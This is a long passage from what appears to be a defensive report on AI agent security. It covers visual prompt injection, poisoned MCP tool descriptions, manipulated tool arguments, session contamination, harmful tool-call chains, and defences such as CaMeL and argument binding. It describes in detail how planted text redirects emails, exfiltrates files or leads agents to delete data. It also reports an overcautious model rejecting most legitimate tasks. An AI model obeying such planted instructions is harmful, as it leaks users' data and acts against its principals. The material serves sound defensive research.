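| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
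| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

Sonnet 3.7 did far worse in the browser on the first three sites. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to defences that Anthropic builds into its computer-use software and that the browser agents lacked. They may be right, but Sonnet 3.7 did better in the browser on Messenger, and the two groups of agents faced different test cases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the defences from that of the tasks.

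The user's request also made a large difference. On the email client, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the harmful task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to messages, but in only 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send something looks more plausible to an agent that is already writing replies. Writing replies is much of the support agent's work, so testing it only on summaries would probably make it look much safer than it is.

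### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The models in VPI-Bench are now old, and newer ones resist simple attacks much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that no hand-written browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The attacks still failed when Claude models were given different system prompts, including one that told the agent to follow any notices it saw on the page. The researchers conclude that the resistance comes from training rather than defensive instructions.

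The samples are small, though. The main comparison has 16 valid attack episodes per model, and zero successes in 16 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 17%. The researchers also excluded a bank task that each model failed once, because in those cases the agent had merely stopped working.

Results from a fixed attack are also a poor guide to how often an attacker who can try again will succeed. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and Ho (2026) tested fixed and adaptive attacks on newer computer-use agents. A fixed, hand-written injection succeeded in 4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.8 and in none on Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated attacker that learned from its failures and had up to ten attempts per case succeeded in 24% and 28%, respectively. Xiong and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the agent also finished the user's task, so a user who looked only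 at the result might have noticed nothing wrong.

The rates were much higher in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), which tests attacks that look like ordinary web notices. The benchmark has 360 test pages based on ten real websites, each with a pop-up that imitates a human-verification check, a sign-in prompt or a permission request. The pop-up's text contains nothing obviously harmful, and the screenshot doesn't show the button's harmful destination.

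Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works but can't inspect its weights. The attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback, and an automated program rewrites the pop-up after each one. An attack counts as a full compromise if the agent requests the attacker's file, types into the attacker's sign-in page or grants the permission before any alarm can prevent it. Adaptive attacks achieved full compromise in an average of 91.87% of cases across ten defence set-ups for computer-use agents, and 91.99% across eleven for browser agents. Attacks that worked on one agent also worked on others without further changes.

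These rates are not directly comparable with the 24% and 28% from Xiong and colleagues, because the agents and success criteria differ and the actions counted in the newer benchmark look much less suspicious. On a third of its pages, one click on an ordinary-looking button counts as a successful attack. On the sign-in pages, any typed text counts, even if it isn't a working password. A hurried person might click the same buttons. The result is still a concern for an agent with the account manager's credentials, because real sites constantly prompt users to sign in or press "continue", and the agent can't do its job if it always refuses.

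### Converting input to one standard form

The most direct fix is normalisation, which means converting input to one standard form before anything reads it. Software can strip invisible characters, decode common encodings, translate foreign text and extract words from images. The filter, the person and the model then get the same plain text.

Normalisation fails on anything the software can't decode, most notably strongly encrypted text. Blocking all unreadable text would also block legitimate encrypted data. Adversa AI advises reviewing an unreadable block that comes with decoding instructions, but never blocking it automatically. Normalisation can also destroy evidence that someone tried to hide text. If a program extracts white text from a white page, the filter can read it, but the extracted text no longer shows that it was hidden.

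Software that strips invisible characters can change visible text if it misjudges which characters are invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports testing 235 characters likely to be invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of them, and the researchers warn that even these may show up in other programs. Some of the excluded characters control the direction of writing, so their effect depends on the surrounding text.

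A rule that works for English can damage text in other languages. Persian spelling, for example, uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining. A support agent that removed it would misspell words in a customer's message and might fail to match a name to the right record. Translating everything into English also causes problems, because it loses detail and introduces mistakes. If a language model does the translating, it may follow an instruction in the attacker's text instead of translating it.

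Converting images to text discards much of the information that makes them worth accepting. If the haulage firm sends a photograph of a crushed pallet, text extraction will recover the label on the box but no record of the damage.

### Inspecting exactly what the model receives

Another fix is to move the filter to the last step before the model. It would examine the smaller copy of an image, the assembled context window instead of each document, and the output of any decoding program. It might then catch resized images, split instructions and encrypted text, all of which can look harmless earlier. A product could also show the user the smaller image that the model receives.

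The filter still has to recognise the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible tampering but largely missed attacks without them. Their own pop-ups are also difficult to check because the screenshot that a computer-use agent receives doesn't show where the button leads. The check therefore needs information that the model doesn't have, including the page's code and the link's destination.

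Some defences for browser agents do read text from the page. If the reported 91.99% attack success rate is a simple average of the eleven set-ups, even the best set-up let through at least 12% of the attacks, since the other ten could not have exceeded 100%. Telling the model to be careful is easier but doesn't seem to work reliably. Cao and colleagues added a warning to the system prompt, which lowered attack success rates for some combinations of model and site and raised them for others.

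Each extra inspection takes time and money, especially if a filter rereads a long context window at every step. It also causes false alarms. For example, a company's security team has good reasons to send emails that quote prompt injections, and its agent needs to be able to summarise them.

Very cautious models can also fail at legitimate tasks. *Conartist* (2026) tested computer-use agents on OpenClaw while attacking them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.67% of its legitimate tasks overall, and none under the more explicit attacks, because it tended to reject suspicious screenshots outright. This protects the user's data, but anyone who can place an obvious attack on a page may be able to stop the agent from working there.

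### Limiting what untrusted content can cause

Developers can also follow David C's advice to limit what a successful injection can do. Adversa AI recommends reading untrusted content in a separate context that has no tools or credentials and returns only structured data. For the invoice ticket, that might be a customer number, an invoice number and the type of complaint. Microsoft advises recording where each part of the context came from, keeping trusted text apart from retrieved text, and limiting how much outside content can influence a session. These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so it matters less whether the instruction was encrypted, split up or hidden in a picture.

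The limits can have gaps. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, describes a rule meant to stop attackers from smuggling data out in web addresses. The tool that Claude uses to open web pages can open only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. A researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way around this rule. Structured data can also be false. An attacker who can't make the agent send an email might still get it to record the wrong invoice number.

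Legitimate users lose some convenience. Under a rule like Claude's, an agent couldn't open a link in a customer's email unless the user typed the address or a search returned it. An agent that reads screenshots in isolation could identify an error message, but it would need approval before following the repair steps in the same screenshot.

Separating trusted from untrusted content is hardest for computer-use agents, because the trusted parts of the screen and a hostile advertisement arrive in one image. Cao and colleagues suggest that operating systems should distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and require extra verification before the agent takes a risky action such as deleting a file. That could stop several of the attacks in VPI-Bench, but it would help less with the false sign-in pages, because filling in forms is a large part of what people want browser agents to do.

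## Manipulated tool arguments

An agent can choose the right tool and still do damage by filling in a wrong value. Suppose the account manager tells the support agent to send the haulage firm its corrected invoice. The agent attaches the right file and calls the email tool, but addresses the message to someone outside the firm. The mail server accepts the call because the address is valid and the manager's credential allows email to anyone. A filter on which tools the agent may use would also allow the call.

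### Where a value comes from

The model reads the email tool's description and schema before it fills in the recipient. The schema can require the recipient to be formatted as an email address, but it can't specify whose address is right for this ticket. The model chooses the address using the whole context window, including the customer record, the attachment and the descriptions of unrelated tools.

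Tool arguments can be wrong even without an attacker. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) studies how changes to tool documents, user queries and tool outputs each lead to wrong arguments. When a request leaves out a required value, models tend to invent a plausible one instead of asking for it, according to research reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). An attacker adds a competing value to the context and gives the model a reason to prefer it.

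A trusted source can still supply the wrong value for a tool argument. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. The address is real and the directory is legitimate, but the user never authorised that recipient. Ameur and colleagues call such values "trusted-but-unauthorized" and say they can also come from old email threads or documents planted by an insider.

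### Arguments grouped by the harm they can do

The table lists five kinds of argument. It includes some tools that the support agent doesn't have yet, such as one for refunds.

| Argument | What a wrong value could do | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient or destination | Send a customer's data to a stranger | The verified contact for the ticket |
| Record identifier | Open or change the wrong invoice | The invoices that belong to the customer |
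| Amount | Refund too much money | The invoice total and a refund limit |
| File path | Attach a private file or overwrite a needed one | The folder set aside for the ticket |
| Query or command text | Read, change or delete data far beyond the task | A fixed command with only a few values left open |

A customer number is also a record identifier, so a wrong one can take the agent across a tenant boundary.

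Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, use a similar grouping to decide which arguments may come from outside text. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should not influence the recipient. A rule for the whole call can't make this distinction, so it either blocks a legitimate summary or lets the page's text determine the recipient.

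Fan and colleagues call arguments like the recipient "authority-bearing", because they direct the agent's authority at a particular person, file or system. Text such as an email body is harder to check, since it often has to come from outside. In the main test by Ameur and colleagues, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded against their full defence, and all 24 changed an email subject, an event description or the contents of a file. An attacker could use such a field to put a phishing message in an email to the right customer. (Free-text arguments can also carry private data out.)

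### Databases and shells behind the tools

Many tools pass their arguments to a database or a command shell. If the tool's code builds the command by joining pieces of text, the tool is open to ordinary SQL or shell injection, except that the model supplies the text. The attacker doesn't need access to the tool, because text in a ticket the model reads can lead it to write the harmful argument.

Parameterised queries keep the database from executing a tool's arguments as SQL, though they can't protect the model. Similarly, a tool can start one fixed program and pass it the values directly, without a shell to interpret them. The program may still treat some values as options, so the tool also has to restrict which values it passes.

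This doesn't help when the argument is the whole query. Ameur and colleagues parse each query and reject those that change data, alter tables, combine result sets or contain several statements. Their full system blocked all 34 query attacks in the main test, while a version without these checks let 24 through. But these checks can miss a request to read another customer's invoices, because its structure can be ordinary. A database account with narrow permissions would limit the damage.

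These flaws are common in MCP servers. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counts 95 CVEs for MCP servers in 2025 (close to Microsoft's figure of 99), after none in 2024. More than 60% of the MCP flaws in its data involve command or code injection, and it recommends strict lists of allowed inputs. In July 2025, Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Protocol Is Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* had already reported findings by Backslash Security that included operating system injection.

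The rise from zero mostly reflects how new the protocol is. The breakdown by type of flaw is less reliable than the total because only 664 of the 6,086 AI-related CVEs have a recorded weakness type. A CVE records a flaw and doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. Automated searches can also produce many false leads. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined over 19,000 repositories of MCP server code and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities AI identified were exploitable.

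### Tool descriptions that affect other tools

Tool descriptions from every connected server share one context window, so the text describing one tool can change the arguments the model passes to another. Attacks that put instructions in these descriptions are called tool poisoning.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrates the attack on Cursor, a coding agent. The security company connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with a tool for adding numbers. The number tool's description contained a false rule about where the email tool had to send messages. When a user asked Cursor to email a named person, it sent the message to the attacker. The altered address appeared in the interaction log only in the arguments of the email call.

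Loading the number tool's description was enough for the attack to work, even if no one used the tool, so a security review limited to the tools that an agent has run would miss the cause. A malicious server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". Willison describes how a tool that looks safe on day one could be sending a user's access keys to an attacker by day seven.

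In another test, the description of a tool for adding numbers included instructions for the model to read private files and put their contents in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, even in the extended view, so the user could approve the addition without seeing the private data sent with it.

Invariant Labs, which sells agent security tools, doesn't report how many times it ran either test, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it worked. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) tested poisoned descriptions on 20 model configurations, using tools from 45 real MCP servers. Descriptions that told the model to change an argument succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% for descriptions that told it to call an unrelated tool during a related task. Wang and colleagues suggest that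 a changed argument is harder for a model to detect because the main action still matches the user's request.

Wang and colleagues counted the calls that models proposed, so a server or an approval screen might have stopped some of them. Their three groups of cases also add up to 1,497, but the stated total is 1,348. In a side experiment, they took attack text that another benchmark places in tool outputs and put it in tool descriptions, where its success rate fell almost to zero. A tester who moved the text from a hostile ticket into a tool description could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was safe from poisoned descriptions.

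The models in that study are now old. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of five attacks that relied on a tool's description, three worked less often on the newer models and two worked equally often. The comparison measures whether a model chose the malicious tool, so it is only indirect evidence about manipulated tool arguments.

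### Measuring wrong values separately from wrong tools

Agents seem to get argument values wrong more often than they choose the wrong tool, even when no one attacks them. In generated test scenarios, *Agent Seer* (2026) reports correct tool selection in 77% of records but fully correct arguments in 42%. Among the records with argument errors, the main problem was an inaccurate value in 223 and a wrong type in 31. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) finds that wrong parameters usually reduced task success by over 12%, while choosing the wrong tool reduced it by less than 8%. Agents often noticed the wrong tool and switched, but tended to continue with a wrong value.

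How common each kind of tool-call error is depends on the tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports that wrong types and invented parameters were relatively rare, while Grok-4 chose the wrong tool in about 24% of cases.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) paired each user task in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark, with the possible attacks and divided the pairs by whether the attack needed a new tool. In 524 pairs, the attack needed at least one tool that the user's task didn't. In another 85, it used only tools that the task already required and changed a sensitive value, such as a recipient or file path. They set aside the remaining 20 because they couldn't compare the tool calls.

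Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs would stop the 524 attacks but none of the other 85. Those 85 are only about 14% of the classified pairs, so an overall score can be good even if the defense fails on all of them. They are much more common in the banking tasks, where they make up 42 of 144 pairs.

Li and colleagues also removed the argument checks from their own defence and kept the rest. The attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack barely changed. They ran this test on a different benchmark with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, so it doesn't show how much the checks help on the 85 pairs. The result does suggest that approving a tool without checking its arguments lets many more attacks succeed.

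### Checking the value before the call runs

The easiest check is a strict schema. It can reject text where a number belongs, cap a refund at the invoice total or offer the model a short list of valid options. But most of the value errors in *Agent Seer* would pass a type check. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* that standard logs might not reveal a wrong value of the correct type. They had some success detecting such errors from a model's internal activity, but this requires access that users of closed models don't have.

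Lists of allowed values work well when the attacker's value clearly comes from outside. Ameur and colleagues tested a simplified version of a published list-based defence. It stopped 19 of 20 attacks adapted from AgentDojo without blocking any legitimate tasks, but it let through 39 of 50 attacks when the wrong values came from trusted internal sources. The support agent has the same problem. Its list would have to include all 12 customer domains, so an email meant for the haulage firm could still go to one of the other 11.

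A more precise check ties each sensitive value to the user's request. In the system by Li and colleagues, a separate model reads only the request and reviewed tool definitions, before the agent sees any outside content. It records which tools the task needs and where each sensitive value must come from. Ordinary code then compares every proposed call with this record. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, the recipient must come from that file. A payment to an account named in a stray message fails the check, even if the amount matches the bill.

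Comparing a tool argument's value with the user's request is stricter than checking whether the value came from a trusted source. In the test with wrong values from internal sources, checking only the source let all 50 attacks through. The full system built by Ameur and colleagues stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 legitimate tasks. A simpler check that required each value to appear word for word in the request stopped the same attacks, but it rejected 16 legitimate tasks because users had written names or descriptions instead of exact values.

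These results depend on good information about what the user wants. Ameur and colleagues gave their system the correct intent for each task and wrote its directory of names by hand. When they tested it on harder-to-identify destinations, only 14 of 30 legitimate requests went through. Their automatic method for classifying arguments also missed about a quarter of the authority-bearing ones. Fan and colleagues tested their automatic system on 20 real MCP tools, where it correctly identified an argument's role 87.1% of the time and its source 77.4%.

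How much ordinary work suffers varies widely between studies. Fan and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on AgentDojo with the three strongest models they tested, but the agents completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. Li and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks on that benchmark with Qwen3-max, and task completion without attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. The models and set-ups differ, so companies that deploy agents need to measure the effect on their own tasks.

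Binding also can't protect a user who has already been deceived. In a further test, Li and colleagues' system wrongly accepted 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

The support agent has a more basic difficulty because the manager asks it to deal with the morning's tickets without naming a recipient for each reply. The company therefore needs a general rule, such as sending replies about a ticket only to the verified contact in that customer's record. This rule works only if customers can't change the record by writing a ticket.

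### Pinned descriptions and approval screens

Checking argument values doesn't stop a poisoned description from reaching the model. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, in which the client stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved description and checks that it hasn't changed. This prevents rug pulls but preserves any malicious text the first reviewer missed. In *mcp tool poisoning* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the Invariant Labs notice, argues that descriptions need the same scrutiny as untrusted code. The reviewer should read the full text the model receives, including the explanation of each argument. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) assumes that attackers can alter both those explanations and the tool's outputs. Pinning doesn't protect against hostile outputs, or against a remote server that changes what a tool does without changing its description.

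Li and colleagues limit the damage by keeping a reviewed list of tools separate from the descriptions the agent reads. A poisoned description can still lead the agent to propose a bad call, but it can't change the rules for approving one. With Qwen3-max, this defence reduced the attack success rate on MCPTox tests from 38.1% to 6.1%.

An approval screen gives the manager a chance to catch what the automatic checks miss, if the software builds it from the actual call. It should show every recipient, the attachment and the message, not the agent's summary of them. The software must then run exactly the call the manager approved. Ameur and colleagues' system stores a hash when it allows a call and refuses to run the call if anything has changed since.

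People may still approve a bad call without reading it. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic article reporting that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. One version of the system by Ameur and colleagues asked the user to decide in 40 of the 50 attacks with wrong values from internal sources. They counted all 40 as blocked, assuming the user always answers correctly. If the user approved everything, the attack success rate would be 80%, not zero. Users are more likely to read prompts that are rare and point out what is unusual, such as a recipient who isn't the ticket's verified contact.

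### Testing for a changed recipient

The tester can adapt the invoice ticket to check for this failure. The haulage firm now asks for a corrected invoice, and the tester uses text in the attachment to try to redirect the reply to an address the tester controls. The attacker has the same access as before, but the boundary is now between the verified contact and everyone else. The system fails the test if it sends any email about the ticket to an address other than the verified contact's.

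The earlier version of this test searches outgoing email for data from the other 11 customers, so it would miss a message that sends only the haulage firm's own invoice to another customer. In this version, the tester saves the verified address before the run and compares it with the recipients in the mail server's log. The comparison has to cover every address in every recipient field. Ameur and colleagues found that their own software let an extra address through because it compared a list of recipients as one piece of text.

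The tester should also record how far each attempt got. Ameur and colleagues ran 110 attacks against an agent using GPT-4o mini. The model proposed a corrupted call in 17, and their system blocked all 17, so the final success rate of zero depended on the checks as well as the model. In 16 of the 17 cases, the instruction and the false value were in separate documents. Attacks with a direct instruction produced no corrupted calls, so a single hostile attachment with an obvious instruction would be a weak test of the support agent.

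Three variants would help locate the cause of a failure. In the first, the tester leaves the ticket clean and connects a test server with a poisoned tool description, which checks whether the company reviews and pins its tools. In the second, the tester removes all hostile text but leaves a former employee's address in an old email thread, to see whether the agent uses it instead of the current contact. In the third, the haulage firm has legitimately changed its billing contact and the company has updated the record. The agent should use the new address, and a defence that blocks it fails the test.

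## Permitted actions combined into prohibited outcomes

An agent can make two calls with correct arguments and still break a rule, because some rules concern what the calls do together. The support agent may read the haulage firm's record and may email outsiders, such as a courier who has lost a parcel, but it may not email the record to the courier. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, sum up this distinction as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". A guard that checks one call at a time allows the lookup because the manager's credential covers the record, and allows the email because the courier is a legitimate recipient.

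### A rule about where data goes

To cover this case, the company can write its rule as a condition on data flow. If an email the agent sends draws on any customer's record, every recipient must be a verified contact of that customer. This rule allows an email asking the courier about its opening hours but blocks the same email if it includes the haulage firm's credit limit, even though the tool, recipient and permissions are the same.

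A program can enforce such a rule only if it keeps the right history. The table gives examples for the support agent.

| Rule | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|
| Never email a blocked address | The current call |
| Look up the invoice before refunding it | Which calls came earlier, and in what order |
| Share at most five contact details with one outsider | A running total |
| Send a customer's data only to that customer | Where each part of the message came from |
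| Don't let one customer's prices affect another's quote | What the agent would have written if those prices were different |

A list of earlier calls is easy to keep, but it supports only a crude version of the data rule, such as blocking all outside email once the agent has opened a record, which would also stop the reply to the haulage firm. Even a complete history may lack a fact that the rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes violations that a model can't reliably detect because the tools never returned the relevant details, such as who may see a file. To catch these, the checker needs its own access to the company's directory.

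Agents break rules about the order of actions even when no one is attacking them. In simulated customer-service work, *LEANGUARD* (2026) stopped 411 tool calls that came at the wrong time, mostly because the agent tried to act before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record.

### When one run isn't enough

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that requires a running total: an agent could share parts of a user's calendar, but the user had consented to only a limited amount of disclosure overall. With no guard, an agent using Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the user's purpose left 20 failures. A guard that added up the disclosures left none, and it blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even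 without a guard.

The last rule in the table is harder to enforce. It requires two runs to have the same output if they differ only in information the agent shouldn't use. Suppose the agent reads a competitor's prices and then offers the haulage firm a slightly lower one. The email contains none of the competitor's data, and the offer might have been the same anyway. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to one run can't catch this kind of violation without false alarms, because any single run could have come from an agent that obeys the rule.

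They also showed nine language models an example of such a violation, one step at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it three times, but it also blocked a harmless version once. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation every time and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17 of 30 trials.

A tester can use the same method on the support agent by running one ticket many times with each of two sets of competitor prices. A poor measure can make this comparison show a leak that didn't happen. Pandey and colleagues at first found an apparent leak in Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it came from software that counted a word in the replies. The agent had offered the same meeting times in both conditions, and the final count was zero leaks in 80 trials.

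### Session context contamination

An attacker can also influence a sequence before it starts. Microsoft defines session context contamination as introducing data early in a session that biases the agent's later reasoning without triggering a safety control at any step. For example, a morning ticket that makes no request might mention that one customer, a haulage firm, now handles billing for another. When the haulage firm requests the other customer's invoices that afternoon, the agent may find the request reasonable.

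Unlike an instruction split into pieces, contamination may contain no command for a filter to find, even if the filter reads the whole context window. The contamination may be only a false claim that looks like ordinary business information.

The closest published test is probably "objective drifting" in Jiang, Wang and colleagues' *AgentLAB* (2026). A user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheap products, and the attacker uses product descriptions and search results to shift the agent's priorities over several steps. The attack succeeded in 73.7% of cases on GPT-5.1, 15.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating the user's request at every round reduced GPT-5.1's rate to 31.0%, and a classifier that scanned tool results for malicious instructions reduced it to 7.8%. The classifier might do worse if the attacker planted only false facts.

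Microsoft's red team found contamination highly effective and hard to detect, because no single input looked clearly abnormal and most systems didn't analyse behavior across the full session. The team recommends monitoring sessions for content that accumulates in unusual ways. The support agent could also start a new session for each ticket, though it would then lose useful context when one problem produces several tickets.

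### Studies of harmful tool chains

The most detailed study of harmful sequences is *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for sequential tool attack chaining. It has 483 cases, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless. In one case, the agent compresses an important document and deletes the original because a copy exists. It then deletes all compressed files, including the only remaining copy.

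A language model planned each chain, and the researchers' software ran the calls in a simulated environment to confirm that they worked. The agent under test received a conversation history in which the earlier steps had already happened. An automated attacker then had up to three turns to get the agent to take the last step. Across eight models, the attacker's average success rate was 80.0% after the first turn and 91.2% after the third. The rate for GPT-4.1 reached 93.4%.

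These rates partly reflect the set-up, in which the attacker was the agent's own user and knew all the tools and data. The agents hadn't agreed to the earlier steps themselves, although Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could also fabricate such a history. In a subset of 390 cases, requesting only the final step, with no history, succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full chain. In a small test with live file and browser tools, where the attacker knew much less, prepared chains succeeded in 35.5% of cases and improvised attacks in 12.5%.

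The defences mostly delayed the attack. Asking GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before every call reduced first-turn attack success from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose to 86.7% by the third turn. ToolShield, a defence that adds lessons from earlier attacks to the system prompt, worked better, with a final attack success rate of 78.1%. Attackers who knew the exact wording of a defence prompt did 7 to 10 percentage points worse, because they tried to argue their way around it and gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

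Jiang and colleagues ran similar attacks on somewhat newer models. Tool chaining succeeded in 73.3% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 27.2% for attempts to persuade the same model to do the whole harmful task. A safety reminder lowered the chaining rate to 57.9%, and a classifier that screened prompts lowered it to 46.7%.

In all of these chaining tests the attacker talks directly to the agent, which the haulage firm can't do. Jiang and colleagues also tested an attack closer to the firm's position, in which the attacker plants text in content that the agent reads and invents intermediate steps to connect the user's task to the harmful one. On GPT-5.1 this succeeded in 21.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% for a single planted instruction. Both attacks failed every time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent that resists a single planted instruction may therefore still follow a plausible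 series of them, but this depends heavily on the model.

### Human approval

Microsoft's red team consistently exploited approval bypasses, which sometimes relied on a series of steps that each seemed too minor to review. Microsoft recommends changing when the software requests approval and what it shows.

Ordinary code should decide when an action needs approval, because a model making that decision may sometimes skip the approval step. The software should also split a compound action into its parts before asking for approval. Microsoft also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many people, and monitoring for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

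Splitting an action into parts could recreate the original problem if the manager sees only "read record" and "send email". The approval screen for the courier email should also show that the credit limit came from the haulage firm's record. Like Ameur and colleagues' system, *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request, which here includes the document version.

### The lethal trifecta

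The agent's owner can look for dangerous combinations before the agent runs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content and have the agent send out the private data, by email or another route. The support agent has all three because it can access customer records, tickets and a mail tool.

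Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. For example, the company could let the agent write drafts that only the manager can send. Removing one doesn't prevent every harmful combination, though. The *STAC* agent that destroys a document needs no outgoing channel, and its instructions come from the user.

Software could also apply the trifecta as a rule during a session, by blocking outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and untrusted text. This would stop the support agent from sending messages on almost every ticket, so to remain useful, the agent needs a system that tracks which data is going where.

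### CaMeL and data-flow tracking

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from untrusted content and tracks where data comes from. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model, the planner, reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice ticket, the program might extract the invoice number, look up the invoice and email it to the verified contact. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the invoice number.

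An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. A policy checks those labels before each tool call. A hostile sentence in the attachment can't add an email to the program, because the planner never receives it. If the sentence makes the quarantined model return the number of an invoice that the haulage firm isn't allowed to read, the policy can block the email.

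CaMeL's policies run at the moment of each call, so they aren't well suited to rules about what must happen later. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It looks for paths that break a rule, such as isolating a computer before confirming that it is the right one, and gives the planner an example of such a path to help it fix the program. In one test, the check caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. But the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

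The tracking can have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL could miss information revealed by which branch of a program didn't run. CaMeL's retry loop is also outside the tracked code, so repeated failures could gradually reveal a secret. They built an alternative with computer-checked proofs about how labels spread. Neither system is designed to stop a malicious user, since both treat the user's request as trusted.

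### The cost in completed tasks

According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL originally completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with its security guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Later tests found much larger drops in task completion. The table also includes TypeGuard, a system similar to CaMeL that Garby and colleagues discuss, and SecureClaw. All the figures are for tasks without attacks.

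| System and tasks | Comparison system | Completed by comparison system | Completed with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo, original result | No defence | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with policies off | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, banking, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL with policies off | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| TypeGuard, Slack | TypeGuard with policies off | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| SecureClaw, AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | No defence | 70.1% | 60.8% |

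Tasks can go unfinished because of planning errors as well as flow rules. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the planner had written a program that didn't do what the user asked.

In the banking reruns by Garby and colleagues, no attack succeeded with CaMeL's policies on, and only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with them off. The policies therefore prevented very few additional attacks while nearly halving the number of completed tasks. However, the benchmark is a weak test of the policies. In about two-thirds of its banking cases, the attack needs a tool or file that the planner would never include for the user's task, so separating the planner is usually enough to stop it. Separation may not stop the courier email, because a legitimate plan could already contain both the lookup and the email.

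### Do flow rules block ordinary work?

They often do. For example, the courier needs the haulage firm's address, which is in the customer record, to deliver a replacement parcel. The rule from the start of this section would block an email containing that address as well as the one containing the credit limit. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) warns that a defence can stop leaks and still break legitimate workflows or push an agent into unsafe alternatives. Similarly, the manager might respond to the blocked email by forwarding the whole record by hand.

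One response is to allow explicit exceptions. TypeGuard's developers say that many benchmark tasks require flows "no secure policy would admit", and they suggest asking the user to confirm them. Garby and colleagues let the planner approve particular uses of untrusted data before it sees any of that data. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on, although the margin of error is about 19 points because there were only 16 tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing the exceptions reduced completion from 75% to 62.5%.

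The exceptions let attacks succeed in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were on a task where the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't help much here, because the user asked the agent to follow the file.

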